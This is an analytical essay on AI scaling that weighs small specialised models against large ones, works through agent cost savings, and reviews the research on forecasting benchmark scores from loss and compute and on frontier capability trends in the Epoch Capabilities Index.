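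Developers can teach a model a rare skill with less compute by making the skill more common in the training data. Suppose a pattern that matters in contract law appears once in every 10 million tokens of web text. A trillion tokens of web text would then contain 100,000 examples. If a developer collects legal text in which the pattern appears once in every 10,000 tokens, a billion tokens would contain just as many examples, and training a model of the same size on them would take a thousandth of the compute.

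A specialised model can also be smaller. A network trained on the web learns celebrity gossip, forum slang and advertising copy before it learns anything as rare as contract law, and it needs parameters to store them. A network trained on legal text can use those parameters for law. How hard people find a subject has little bearing on how many parameters a network needs for it. Formal proofs can become fairly easy to predict once a network has seen enough of them, while a stranger's blog remains full of names and turns of phrase that nobody could guess.

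This probably explains a good part of the improvement on Hooker's leaderboard. As developers chose more mathematics, code and textbook-like writing, their training data came to resemble the test questions, and small models could learn skills that had been beyond them. The improvement is real for users whose work resembles the tests, but it may be much smaller for others than the scores suggest. Even within one science, the match between data and task can matter more than size. *GENEB* (2026), a comparison of 40 genomic models, found that one with 86 million parameters beat another with 7 billion, and attributes such results to domain mismatch rather than a failure of scaling.

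The calculation above favours the specialist model in two ways. First, it assumes that enough legal text exists. Examples of many valuable skills are rare on the web because few people have those skills and fewer write them down, so a developer has to pay experts to produce examples or generate them with a larger model. Second, it assumes that a model learns as much from an example in a narrow collection as from one in a broad collection. If the billion tokens contain the same few contracts with the names changed, the model may memorise them.

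More importantly, a large model can train on the selected text too. It would learn what the small model learns, and then learn patterns that are rare even in legal writing. So better data reduces the model size a developer needs for a given level of skill, as the weak claim requires, but it doesn't give a small model an advantage over a large one trained on the same data.

### Whether the best specialist has to be small

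*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* gives a more general argument for the strong claim. A system that uses all its capacity and compute on one task should typically improve more on that task than a system that also covers unrelated ones. Multilingual models provide some evidence for this. Hooker describes what researchers call the curse of multilinguality, where a model that covers more languages does worse in each of them than a single-language model of the same size.

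The argument for specialisation depends on comparing models of the same size. A developer who wants a multilingual model to catch up can make it bigger, and the argument then becomes one about cost. It also depends on the tasks being unrelated. If law and accounting share a lot, as in the argument for breadth, then the capacity a model uses for one also helps with the other. The penalty for breadth is therefore likely to be small for neighbouring subjects and large for unrelated ones such as protein sequences and French poetry.

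The paper also counts mixture-of-experts models as evidence for specialisation, but these are typically very large models, each trained as a whole on general data. Their success is weak evidence on whether a company should train a small legal model separately, and supporters of the large-model view can reasonably claim it for their own side.

The version in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* has a further problem because it relies on knowledge graphs and formal rules, which closely resemble the built-in human knowledge that lost to learning and search in Sutton's history of AI. The proposal could still succeed in fields where people have already written down reliable rules, or where a program can check the answer. In other fields, somebody has to build and maintain the graph, and Sutton's history suggests that learned systems usually end up outperforming ones built this way.

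A large specialist model, such as ESM3, is an alternative to both views. If specialising helps, and larger models do better when trained the same way, then the best system in a field with plenty of data should be both large and specialised. The strong claim for small specialists therefore needs a reason for them to stay small, and the most plausible one is a shortage of data. A large model can easily memorise a few thousand patient records without learning anything useful from them.

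### Small models inside agents

Belcak and colleagues define a small language model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough to be practical for one user's agent. They call every other language model large. In 2025, most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters counted as small. A developer can specialise a small model by fine-tuning it for one of the agent's jobs, but the definition doesn't require this.

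Belcak and colleagues' main observation is that an agent uses only a tiny part of what a large model can do. Programmers write long, careful prompts to restrict a general model to a narrow task, such as extracting dates from invoices in a fixed format. The agent's other software needs exactly that format, and a stray sentence can break it. A small model trained on one format might be more dependable. According to Belcak and colleagues, serving a model with 7 billion parameters also involves only a tenth to a thirtieth of the delay, energy and computation of serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

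That estimate comes from a survey and three web articles rather than original measurements, but it is roughly what one would expect. At two operations per parameter for each token, the large model needs between 10 and 25 times as many operations as the 7-billion-parameter model. The gap is smaller if the large model is a mixture of experts. One with 400 billion parameters that uses 20 billion for each token needs only about three times as many operations as the 7-billion model, although the operator must still pay for enough memory to hold all 400 billion.

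Belcak and colleagues describe how to move an existing agent from a large model to small ones:

1. Record every request that the agent sends to the large model, and every response, except for conversation with the user.
2. Once there are about 10,000 to 100,000 examples, remove personal and confidential data.
3. Use clustering software to sort the requests into groups of similar ones, such as summarising one type of document or working out what a user wants.
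4. Choose one or more small models as candidates for each group, judging them by their abilities, licence and memory needs.
5. Fine-tune each small model on the examples from its group. A developer can also use distillation here, training the small model to imitate the large one's outputs.
6. Retrain the small models from time to time, along with the router that decides which model gets each request, as the agent's work changes.

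The procedure makes good use of the records companies already have of their agents' activity. But the large model produced the recorded responses, so the small model learns from the large model's outputs even without formal distillation.

The paper considers the objection that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, however narrow the task. It replies that scaling studies usually keep the architecture fixed, while small models can benefit from designs of their own. A developer can also fine-tune a small model for the task, or let it reason for longer at little cost. These replies show how a small model can become good enough, but not that it would beat a large one, which a developer can also fine-tune and let reason for longer.

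Last, they argue that broad understanding helps with complicated problems, but that an agent breaks these into steps so simple that it hardly matters. This is plausible for the steps, but something still has to break up the problem, notice when a step has gone wrong and put the results together. A programmer can write that part once if the work is routine, but when every case is different, the model that does the planning has to do the difficult thinking, and they themselves would often use a large one.

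### How they estimated the share that could move

The paper's most quoted estimate is that small models could take over 40% to 70% of an agent's requests. This range comes from an appendix on three open-source agents. The estimate is 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company by having models play roles such as product manager and engineer; 40% for Open Operator, which automates office workflows; and 70% for Cradle, which operates a computer by looking at screenshots.

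In each case, the paper lists the ways the agent uses a large model and estimates what percentage of them a small model could handle. It assigns routine code, simple commands and repeated clicks to small models, and leaves architectural decisions, long conversations and unexpected errors to the large one. The appendix doesn't report any experiment, such as counting requests, or replacing a model and measuring how many tasks the agent then completed. The paper fairly calls its figures estimates, but they are informed guesses by people arguing for a position, and readers shouldn't treat them as results.

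The authors asked for criticism and promised to publish it. Nvidia's research site shows one exchange, from July 2025, and mentions a backlog. In a friendly letter, Alexei Novikov says that many banks can't send customer data to an outside company's model, and that small models would help them adopt agents. He also suggests that the authors respond to people who think a large reasoning model can replace a carefully designed chain of steps. The authors acknowledge that some people argue this and reply that small models can reason as well. Neither Novikov nor the authors discuss the 40% to 70% figure.

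The paper comes from researchers at the chip maker Nvidia, but I doubt that the affiliation tells us much about who is right. Nvidia sells enormous numbers of chips to companies that run large models, so a shift to small models could hurt its sales. But it also makes small models, software for serving them and consumer chips that run them, and the paper uses examples of all three. Cheaper agents might also mean many more agents, all of which need chips.

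### What a company would save

Suppose a company pays $100 for its agent's requests to a large model, and every request costs the same. If it moves 60% of them to a small model at one twentieth of the price, those requests cost $60 × 0.05 = $3. The other 40% still cost $40, so the total bill falls to $43.

Now suppose the small model fails on a tenth of its requests and the large model has to redo them. That adds 6% of the original requests at full price, or $6, and the bill rises to $49. In general,

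new bill ÷ old bill = (1 − s) + s × p + s × f

where s is the share of requests that the company moves, p is the small model's price relative to the large one's, and f is the share of moved requests that fail. With p at one twentieth and f at one tenth, the three estimates in the paper give:

| Share moved | Bill if nothing fails | Bill if a tenth fail | Large model's share of that last bill |
|---|---|---|---|
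| 40% | 62% | 66% | 97% |
| 60% | 43% | 49% | 94% |
| 70% | 33.5% | 40.5% | 91% |

The company can cut its spending by about half, which is a very good reason to try this. The large model now accounts for $46 of the remaining $49, so halving its price would save another $23, while making the small model free would save only $3. A company that has moved most of its requests to small models should therefore still care mainly about the price of the large one.

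Assuming that every request costs the same overstates the savings from the small model. The planning and debugging requests that stay with the large model tend to be long. If the 60% of requests that moved made up only 30% of the original spending, the bill would fall to $71.50 without failures and $74.50 with them. The company also has to detect the failures, and checking an answer can cost nearly as much as producing it.

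Another cost is idle hardware. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that a specialist's servers are harder to keep busy than a general model's, and that companies often forget to count the staff who maintain them. Suppose the small model's server does useful work for only a tenth as much of the day as the large model's. Each request then costs ten times as much, or half the large model's price, and the company's bill is $70 before any failures. The researchers think better scheduling software and falling set-up costs will help, but they say the question is still open. A business with millions of similar requests a day will probably save a lot, while one with a few hundred should probably keep using the large model.

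### The price of scale

In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) consider the many uses of machine learning beyond language models. They don't deny that scale is sometimes useful, but argue that its benefits level off on many tasks while its costs continue to rise.

The evidence for this view includes plots of performance against model size or training time for six kinds of task, among them outlining organs in medical scans, detecting objects in photographs and predicting values in tables. In many of the plots, scores improve little beyond a certain size. A 0.7-gigabyte model, with about 350 million parameters, does well at detecting objects. For data in tables, which is what most businesses have, methods built from decision trees predict better than neural networks and train much faster. In a study of epilepsy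 patients, simple logistic regression predicted seizures after treatment as well as deep learning did.

The plots compare models with different designs and from different years, so they share the weakness of the Falcon comparison. A curve can also flatten because the test has too few difficult questions. But this hardly matters for the weak claim. If a hospital needs to outline a kidney and a small model does it well, the hospital has little use for a test that would distinguish the small model from a giant one.

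Varoquaux and colleagues report that the size of large models was doubling every five months, while the price of a gigabyte of memory had barely changed for a decade. At that rate, models would grow about 28-fold in two years, and so would the cost of the memory to hold them. They also cite an extrapolation from 1,527 papers that reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, would take another 567 times the compute. Both figures assume that developers keep using the same methods. Model size was growing more than fivefold a year, which is faster than Hooker expected of most laboratories by 2026, so the trend was already a poor guide to future growth.

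The paper also argues that the pursuit of size harms research, because reviewers ask for large experiments that universities can't afford, and academics become dependent on a few companies. This may well be true, and it would be a reason to fund other work, but it isn't evidence about which models will perform best.

### When models are good enough

In July 2026, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel compared language models to airliners in *When will language models be good enough?* Aircraft had become faster for decades, and in the 1960s Boeing expected supersonic passenger jets to come next and treated the 747 as something of a side project. About 60 years later, most airliners resemble the 747, because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing wasn't worth the cost and the noise. Raffel asks whether the next large models will be the supersonic jets of AI. He cites an estimate by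 the research group Epoch AI that training costs rise about fivefold each year, and leaked OpenAI documents that suggest training costs of roughly $10 billion.

Raffel gives the example of Simon Willison, a programmer who asked Anthropic's Fable model to fix a small fault in a web page. Fable built its own system for running the page and taking screenshots, and after a great deal of computation it changed two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. He also points to reports that recent open models small enough to run on modest home computers are nearly as useful for programming as the best closed models of late 2025. He suspects that a "big enough" model is a lot smaller than those at the current frontier.

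I think he is right about a large class of work. As in his example, nobody needs a model that can settle an open problem in mathematics to get a taco recipe. The airliner comparison is weaker for work that no model can do yet. A passenger on a faster plane still arrives in the same city, whereas a better model may find a drug or a proof that a cheaper one would never find. For that kind of work, there is no obvious point at which a model is good enough, and buyers may be willing to pay for a very expensive model that succeeds only occasionally.

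Raffel also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the same performance would need only about a twenty-third of the compute after three years. This strongly supports the weak claim, because jobs that need a frontier model today could move to much smaller ones quite soon. It supports the strong claim less, since the developers of the largest models can use many of the same improvements, and somebody has to reach a level of performance before anyone can reduce the compute it needs.

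## Whether falling loss predicts performance on tasks

A developer can forecast the loss of its next model fairly well. Researchers try to forecast the model's performance on tasks either by predicting the loss and converting it into a score, or by fitting a curve directly from compute to score. Some published attempts come within about two percentage points of the actual score, while others find no usable trend.

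### How a score can jump while loss falls smoothly

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get every one right. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 95% per step it succeeds about 36% of the time, and at 99% about 82%.

| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps |
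|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.357 | 0.08% | practically 0 |
| 80% | 0.223 | 1.2% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 82% | 37% |

Imagine a developer who has only the models in the first two rows. Out of 100 such tasks, the weaker model would probably complete none and the stronger one about one, so the developer might well conclude that larger models weren't helping. Yet the loss per step has fallen by more than a third, and two further halvings would bring the success rate to about a third. The success rate depends exponentially on the loss per step:

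success = e^(−20 × loss per step)

If the loss per step falls as a power law in compute, the success rate stays near zero over a wide range of compute, then climbs steeply and levels off near 100%. This can happen without any sudden change inside the model. OpenAI's curve for GPT-4's Python scores had much the same shape.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, describes success on a long task as a property of the whole course of the work, including whether the agent keeps track of what it has done and recovers from errors. If a model gets 10% of steps wrong but notices and repairs half of those mistakes, its effective accuracy is 95%, and its success rate on a 20-step task triples from 12% to 36%. But a mistake that it doesn't notice can also make every later step harder. Pretraining loss doesn't measure error on each step, because it is an average over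 web text that includes many tokens unrelated to the task. The example therefore explains why the success rate can rise steeply, but a forecaster can't use it to predict where the steep part begins.

Multiple-choice tests make scores harder to predict from loss, because loss depends only on the probability the model gives the right answer, while the score depends on whether any wrong answer gets a higher probability. A model that gives the right option 40% will choose it if the other three have 20% each, but not if one of them has 45%.

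### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities. Their definition, quoted in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), covers abilities that smaller models lack, larger models have, and nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. As models grow, scores stay close to the level of random guessing and then, past some scale, rise well above that level. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Wei's team added that plenty of abilities are not emergent.

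Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that the jump often comes from the metric. An almost perfect answer scores zero on a test that accepts only perfect ones. If researchers instead count the tokens they would have to change to correct the answer, improvement tends to look smooth. In the 20-step example, giving credit for each correct step would have produced scores of 70%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%, with no sudden jump.

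The objection still explains many of the jumps, so a sudden rise in a score is no longer good evidence of a sudden change in the model. It doesn't help forecasters much, though, because the strict score is often the one that matters. Someone who needs a working program can't use one that is 95% right. Changing the metric also doesn't smooth out every jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent".

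### When equal loss means equal ability

Two models can reach the same loss in different ways, for example one with more parameters and the other with more text. Whether they then have the same abilities seems to depend mainly on the kind of text they were trained on. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how loss on one body of text relates to loss on other texts and on tasks. They found that the pretraining data determines this relationship. Model size, training settings and how text is divided into tokens generally made little difference, and neither did replacing a Transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture.

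In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) adopt the working rule that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss, even when nobody could have named those capabilities in advance. They assume the rule in their experiments and illustrate it in an appendix, so it has less evidence behind it than the scaling laws for loss. It is plausible, however, if models that learn from the same text pick up roughly the same patterns in the same order.

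The rule fails once the data differs. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 public reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web text. The models came from six families and had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They compared this ranking with the models' ranking on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The average agreement was 0.36, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

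They did much better by showing each model a worked solution and measuring how well it predicted each next token, for instance whether the right token was among its top five guesses. They used some benchmarks to learn how to weight 80 such measures, and the agreement on the benchmarks they had held back was 0.81. So the models' predictions contain information about task performance, but averaging over web text loses most of it.

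Even the text on which researchers measure loss can change the conclusion. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models pretrained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, changing only the text used to measure loss and keeping the models and their test scores the same. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, both groups showed the same relationship between loss and score when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed to score much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions and answers, switching from C4 to code reversed which collection looked better.

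A developer that adds compute but keeps its data fixed can therefore treat loss as a decent guide to ability. But developers usually change their data between model generations, and after each change they have to work out again how loss relates to ability.

### How well researchers can forecast scores

The least favorable result in this literature comes from the same paper by Lourie and colleagues, who re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. They tested whether each task's score followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. It did so closely on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

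Some of the tasks in the 61% may still be predictable, because a sudden jump counts as a failure here even though an S-shaped curve might describe it well. Some failures also come from how researchers set up the test. On CommonsenseQA, one project's models improved irregularly while another's followed a clean curve. The projects shared some training data, but one offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar. Lourie's team describes the laws as unreliable under current practice and expects better techniques to help. Its result still means that a forecaster has to check each task rather than assume a simple curve.

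Poor tuning probably adds to the inconsistency. In the 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied settings such as the learning rate. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law even for loss, but with 256 they obtained an accurate one. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than larger ones, so a researcher who tunes small models casually will extrapolate from noisy results.

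Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are much more optimistic. Their team at Apple did 130 training runs with one architecture, on models of up to 17 billion parameters, and skipped loss altogether. At a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted each of 12 benchmarks with

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is the score, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for that benchmark. On multiple-choice tests they first rescaled Q so that guessing counts as zero. This is the curve of the 20-step task again, although they chose it because it fitted the data and not because their benchmarks have steps.

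Krajewski and colleagues fitted the constants on runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They argue that predicting loss first, and then task performance from loss, is less accurate because the errors of the two steps add up. When fitting, they left out runs that scored less than five points above chance. That is sensible, but it means the method needs models that can already do some of the task.

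Schaeffer, who had made the objection about metrics, later led *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, which studies tasks where a model has to write out its solution. None of the 46 tasks behind the 39% figure required this. His team used Pythia, a public family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, a harder set. They held out the model trained with the most compute and predicted its pass rate from models trained with progressively less. Forecasts from compute became useful once the fit included a model with about a hundredth of the target's compute. When all the models in the fit had less than that, the error grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

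They also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability that a model assigns to a reference solution. The constants in that formula were stable even when fitted to models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. But its forecasts were no more accurate overall, and a developer would still have to estimate what probability a new model will assign to the solutions before training it.

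Another approach is to predict a model's scores after its training run has begun. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three from the 39% paper, replaces the formula with a small neural network. The researchers trained it on 144 public training runs, each tested on 66 tasks. The network predicts scores for the last 80% of a new run from the scores in the first 20% and the model's probabilities on individual tokens. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a logistic (S-shaped) formula, even though the researchers gave the formula the true later loss. On new model families, the formula's error was about four times its error on new runs of familiar models.

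This is useful for deciding whether to stop a disappointing run, but by then the developer has already bought the hardware and used a fifth of the compute. The average error is also low partly because some scores barely changed. On MMLU, guessing the average score from the earlier runs gives an error of only 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network.

### When small models score nothing

The difficulty in the first two rows of the 20-step table occurs in practice with Delphi, a public series of models trained with steadily increasing compute. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the developers registered a forecast of the largest model's loss in advance and came within 0.2%, using a three-hundredth of the run's compute. But every Delphi model trained with less than 10²² FLOP solves at most about 2% of GSM8K, while the largest, trained with 10²³, solves 25.9%. *Hinted Scaling Laws*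 (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary S-curve fitted to models of up to 10²² FLOP underpredicted the largest model's score by 12 points.

Their solution is to make the test easier by degrees. They show a model part of a worked solution, or the solution with some of its words hidden, or they let a stronger model that has seen the solution influence each token. With enough help, even weak models get some problems right, and scores then rise smoothly with both help and compute. Apart from terms for the floor and ceiling, their formula is

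score = σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃)

where σ is an S-curve from 0 to 1, H is the amount of help and the βs are fitted constants. More help therefore works like more compute, at a fixed rate of exchange. The researchers fit the formula to small models at every level of help and then set H to zero for the large one.

Van Adrichem and colleagues used hints from the stronger model and results from Delphi models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP to forecast the GSM8K score of the largest model, which used a thousand times more compute. Their forecast was within 3 points of the actual score, while the ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The Delphi result depended on repeated training runs. With one run instead of three for most model sizes, the average error rose from 3.3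 points to 10.2. The method also requires a correct worked solution to every problem, which is hard to supply for questions that nobody has answered yet.

### The best score for a given amount of compute

A company planning a model may want to know what a good team could achieve with the compute it can afford, rather than exactly how its own model will score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate this from about 5,000 existing and more than 2,000 newly tested models, most of which had gone through fine-tuning or other training after pretraining. For each of six benchmarks, they draw an S-shaped boundary that should have 98% of models below it at any given level of pretraining compute. They don't use the single best score because there are too many outliers. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary is at 83% for IFEval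 (which tests whether models follow instructions), 56% for MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU) and 54% for the hardest problems in MATH.

They tested whether the boundary moves by fitting it to models from one period and checking it against models from the next, over four periods ending in March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This test alone is lenient, because a boundary set far too high would have 100% of models below it, only two points off the target. A second measure, which lightly penalises boundaries that are too high, was also stable. Most models released up to March 2026 also stayed below the old boundaries.

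The main exception was mathematics, where the boundary kept rising. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best models with 13 billion parameters went from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems over the period they studied. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, models of that size went from 15% to 52%. (Models this small can still use a lot of training compute. Training one on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.) A company that planned its budget using an early boundary would have predicted performance on knowledge questions reasonably well but badly underestimated performance in mathematics.

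The researchers checked each boundary only over the range of compute that both periods shared. Their results are good evidence that the relationship between compute and the best attainable score stayed stable on several benchmarks for a year or two, but they don't show whether it holds for larger models. Most developers should expect their models to score below the boundary.

### Why the results differ

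| Work | Models | Basis of the prediction | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues (2025) | An earlier study's models, 46 tasks | Loss | None; tests the fit | 39% close to a line |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 130 controlled runs | Compute | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points average error |
| *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* | One public family | Compute | About 100 times | Useful forecasts |
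| van Adrichem and colleagues | Delphi series | Compute and hints | 1,000 times | Within 3 points |
| Hu and colleagues | Public training runs | First fifth of the run | 5 times | 1.99 points average error |
| Zhang and colleagues | Thousands of mixed models | Compute | Later models, same compute | Stable on four of six tasks |

These results conflict less than they seem to. On GSM8K, for example, an ordinary curve worked tolerably for Krajewski's team at Apple but failed on Delphi. A tenth of the Apple team's training data was mathematical reasoning, and its larger models appear to have scored nearly 60%, more than twice the score of the largest Delphi model, with less compute. Its smaller models could already solve some of the problems, which gave the team a trend to extend, while Delphi's smaller models were still on the flat part of the curve. The choice of training data affected both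 how well the models scored and how easy their scores were to forecast.

More simply, distance matters because the same error in an estimated trend can produce a larger forecast error further out. Suppose a model scores 4%, and every tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by 0.50, but a researcher estimates 0.55. With 6.7 times the compute, the forecast is 14% and the true score is 16%. With a hundred times the compute, the forecast is 38% and the true score is 45%. A larger error over a longer distance therefore doesn't necessarily mean the fit was worse.

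The optimistic studies also mostly keep the training recipe fixed. Poor results tend to appear when researchers mix models trained on different data or apply a formula from one model family to another. Zhang's team gets stable results from thousands of mixed models partly because it predicts a ceiling, the best score models can reach with a given amount of compute. Base models trained with more compute often scored lower than ones trained with less, but the ceiling for finished models rose much more consistently.

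This moderately supports the large-model view. A laboratory with its own series of small models and a test on which they score above zero can probably forecast the next model's score to within a few points. An outsider who knows only the size of a new data centre can forecast much less accurately, because the laboratory may change the data and training methods before it uses the hardware.

### Larger runs and longer tasks

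None of these forecasts reaches frontier scale. The largest run predicted in the controlled studies is Delphi's, at 10²³ FLOP, about a seventh of the compute used to train Llama-3 8B in 2024. Companies have made larger forecasts for their own models. OpenAI forecast results for GPT-4, and Krajewski and colleagues describe how Meta forecast Llama 3's multiple-choice scores by using compute to predict the probability of the right answer, then using that probability to predict accuracy. The tasks in these company forecasts were short coding problems and multiple-choice questions.

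The downstream scaling studies also leave out agents that work for hours, partly because of cost. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that a single attempt by a frontier model at one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000, and fitting a scaling law requires many attempts by many models. They suggest giving an agent part of a successful attempt and letting it finish, but leave this to future work.

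Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, study ten recent models on 71 long tasks in research, engineering and similar work. They summarise each model's results on 29 other benchmarks in five numbers, then use those numbers and the model's early progress to predict its average score later in the same attempts. The typical error was 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 for assuming no further progress. On formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started with similar scores and then diverged, so early scores were not enough to rank them. But these forecasts need a finished model with known benchmark results. They don't use pretraining loss or training compute, which are the only information a developer has before it builds the next model.

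## How predictable the frontier has been, and what drove it

A laboratory can use a scaling law to forecast its next model's performance from the compute used to train it. A forecaster can also extend the trend in past scores into next year without knowing how developers trained the models. That trend over time can hold for years without any fixed relationship to compute, and it can break while the scaling laws stay correct, for example if chips run short.

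Outsiders can check the trend in frontier performance over time fairly well because benchmark scores are public. It is much harder for them to check a law that relates frontier performance to hardware and data, because the leading companies have mostly stopped publishing how much of each they use.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is a poor ruler for long-run progress. Most models fail it when it is new, and a few years later the best ones get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). When Epoch AI introduced it, the index drew on nearly 40 of them. The underlying model is an S-curve for each benchmark:

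expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the same S-curve from 0 to 1 as in the forecasts from hints. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 would score 12%, one at 140 would score 50%, one at 150 would score 88% and one at 160 would score 98%. The last ten points of capability add only 10 percentage points to the score, but they would add more on a harder benchmark. Epoch's software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the models' overlapping results, so nobody has to decide by hand which benchmarks are hard.

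The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the fit determines every other model's score. It designed the scale so that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but warns that other things people care about may not grow at the same rate. It also says that developers can inflate a model's score by tuning it for particular benchmarks. A highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, so the index mainly measures the progress of general-purpose models.

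### One break, then a straight line

Epoch AI looked at 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. A line with one bend fitted them better than a straight line. The record rose by about 8.3 points a year before April 2024 (90% interval 6 to 11) and by about 15.5 afterwards (13 to 18). The intervals don't overlap, so the acceleration is fairly secure, although its size could be from 1.3-fold to threefold.

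OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, months after Epoch AI had done that analysis, so Astra can be used to test it. Epoch scored Astra at 167. A later Epoch fit, using data from two days before the release, gives a third forecast.

| Forecast for 3 September 2026 | Start | Points a year | Forecast ECI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate before the bend | 127.3 in April 2024 | 8.3 | 147 | 142 to 154 |
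| Rate after the bend | 154.0 in November 2025 | 15.5 | 166 | 164 to 168 |
| Epoch's September 2026 line | 13 record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 | 14 | 165 | 162 to 171 |

The ranges in the first two rows reflect only the uncertainty in the slope, while the range in the third is Epoch's full 90% interval for the next record-setting model. The forecast based on the old rate missed by 20 points, equal to GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both newer forecasts came within two points.

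The trend broke once and has since held. That is a good result for extrapolation, but the forecasts that worked covered nine months at most, and the one that failed covered 29. Nobody extending the trend line in early 2024 could have foreseen the break. Even with hindsight, Epoch's 90% interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

Progress along the trend line has also been uneven. GPT-4 held the record for about a year after March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus then beat it by less than one point. Since then the lead has changed 17 times, with a median lead lasting about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The record stalled again in the summer of 2026. Claude Fable 5 set it at 162.5 in June, and neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 beat it in July. By the end of August the frontier was two and a half points below the trend, which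 could have been mistaken for a slowdown. Astra's release a week later put it back above the line.

#### How much the scores themselves move

Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch's September data has them at 162.5 and 161.7. Between those dates, Epoch added seven benchmarks to the index, among other changes (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). A drift of about one and a half points is small next to a 20-point miss, but it is more than a tenth of the gain since GPT-5. Epoch fixes the scale at two points, 130 and 150, so recent scores depend on how far the newest benchmarks stretch it. The 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166. A difference of one or two points between a forecast and a result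 therefore means very little.

The shape of the trend is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On the first three measures, the best forecasts came from two separate lines, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for models that don't. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, however, and Epoch's researchers say they can't determine a precise growth rate.

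WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't focused their recent RL on such conditions. WeirdML data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so a change in trend would be hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answers. Progress in other areas, such as legal judgment, may not have sped up in the same way, and the ECI isn't good enough to show whether it did.

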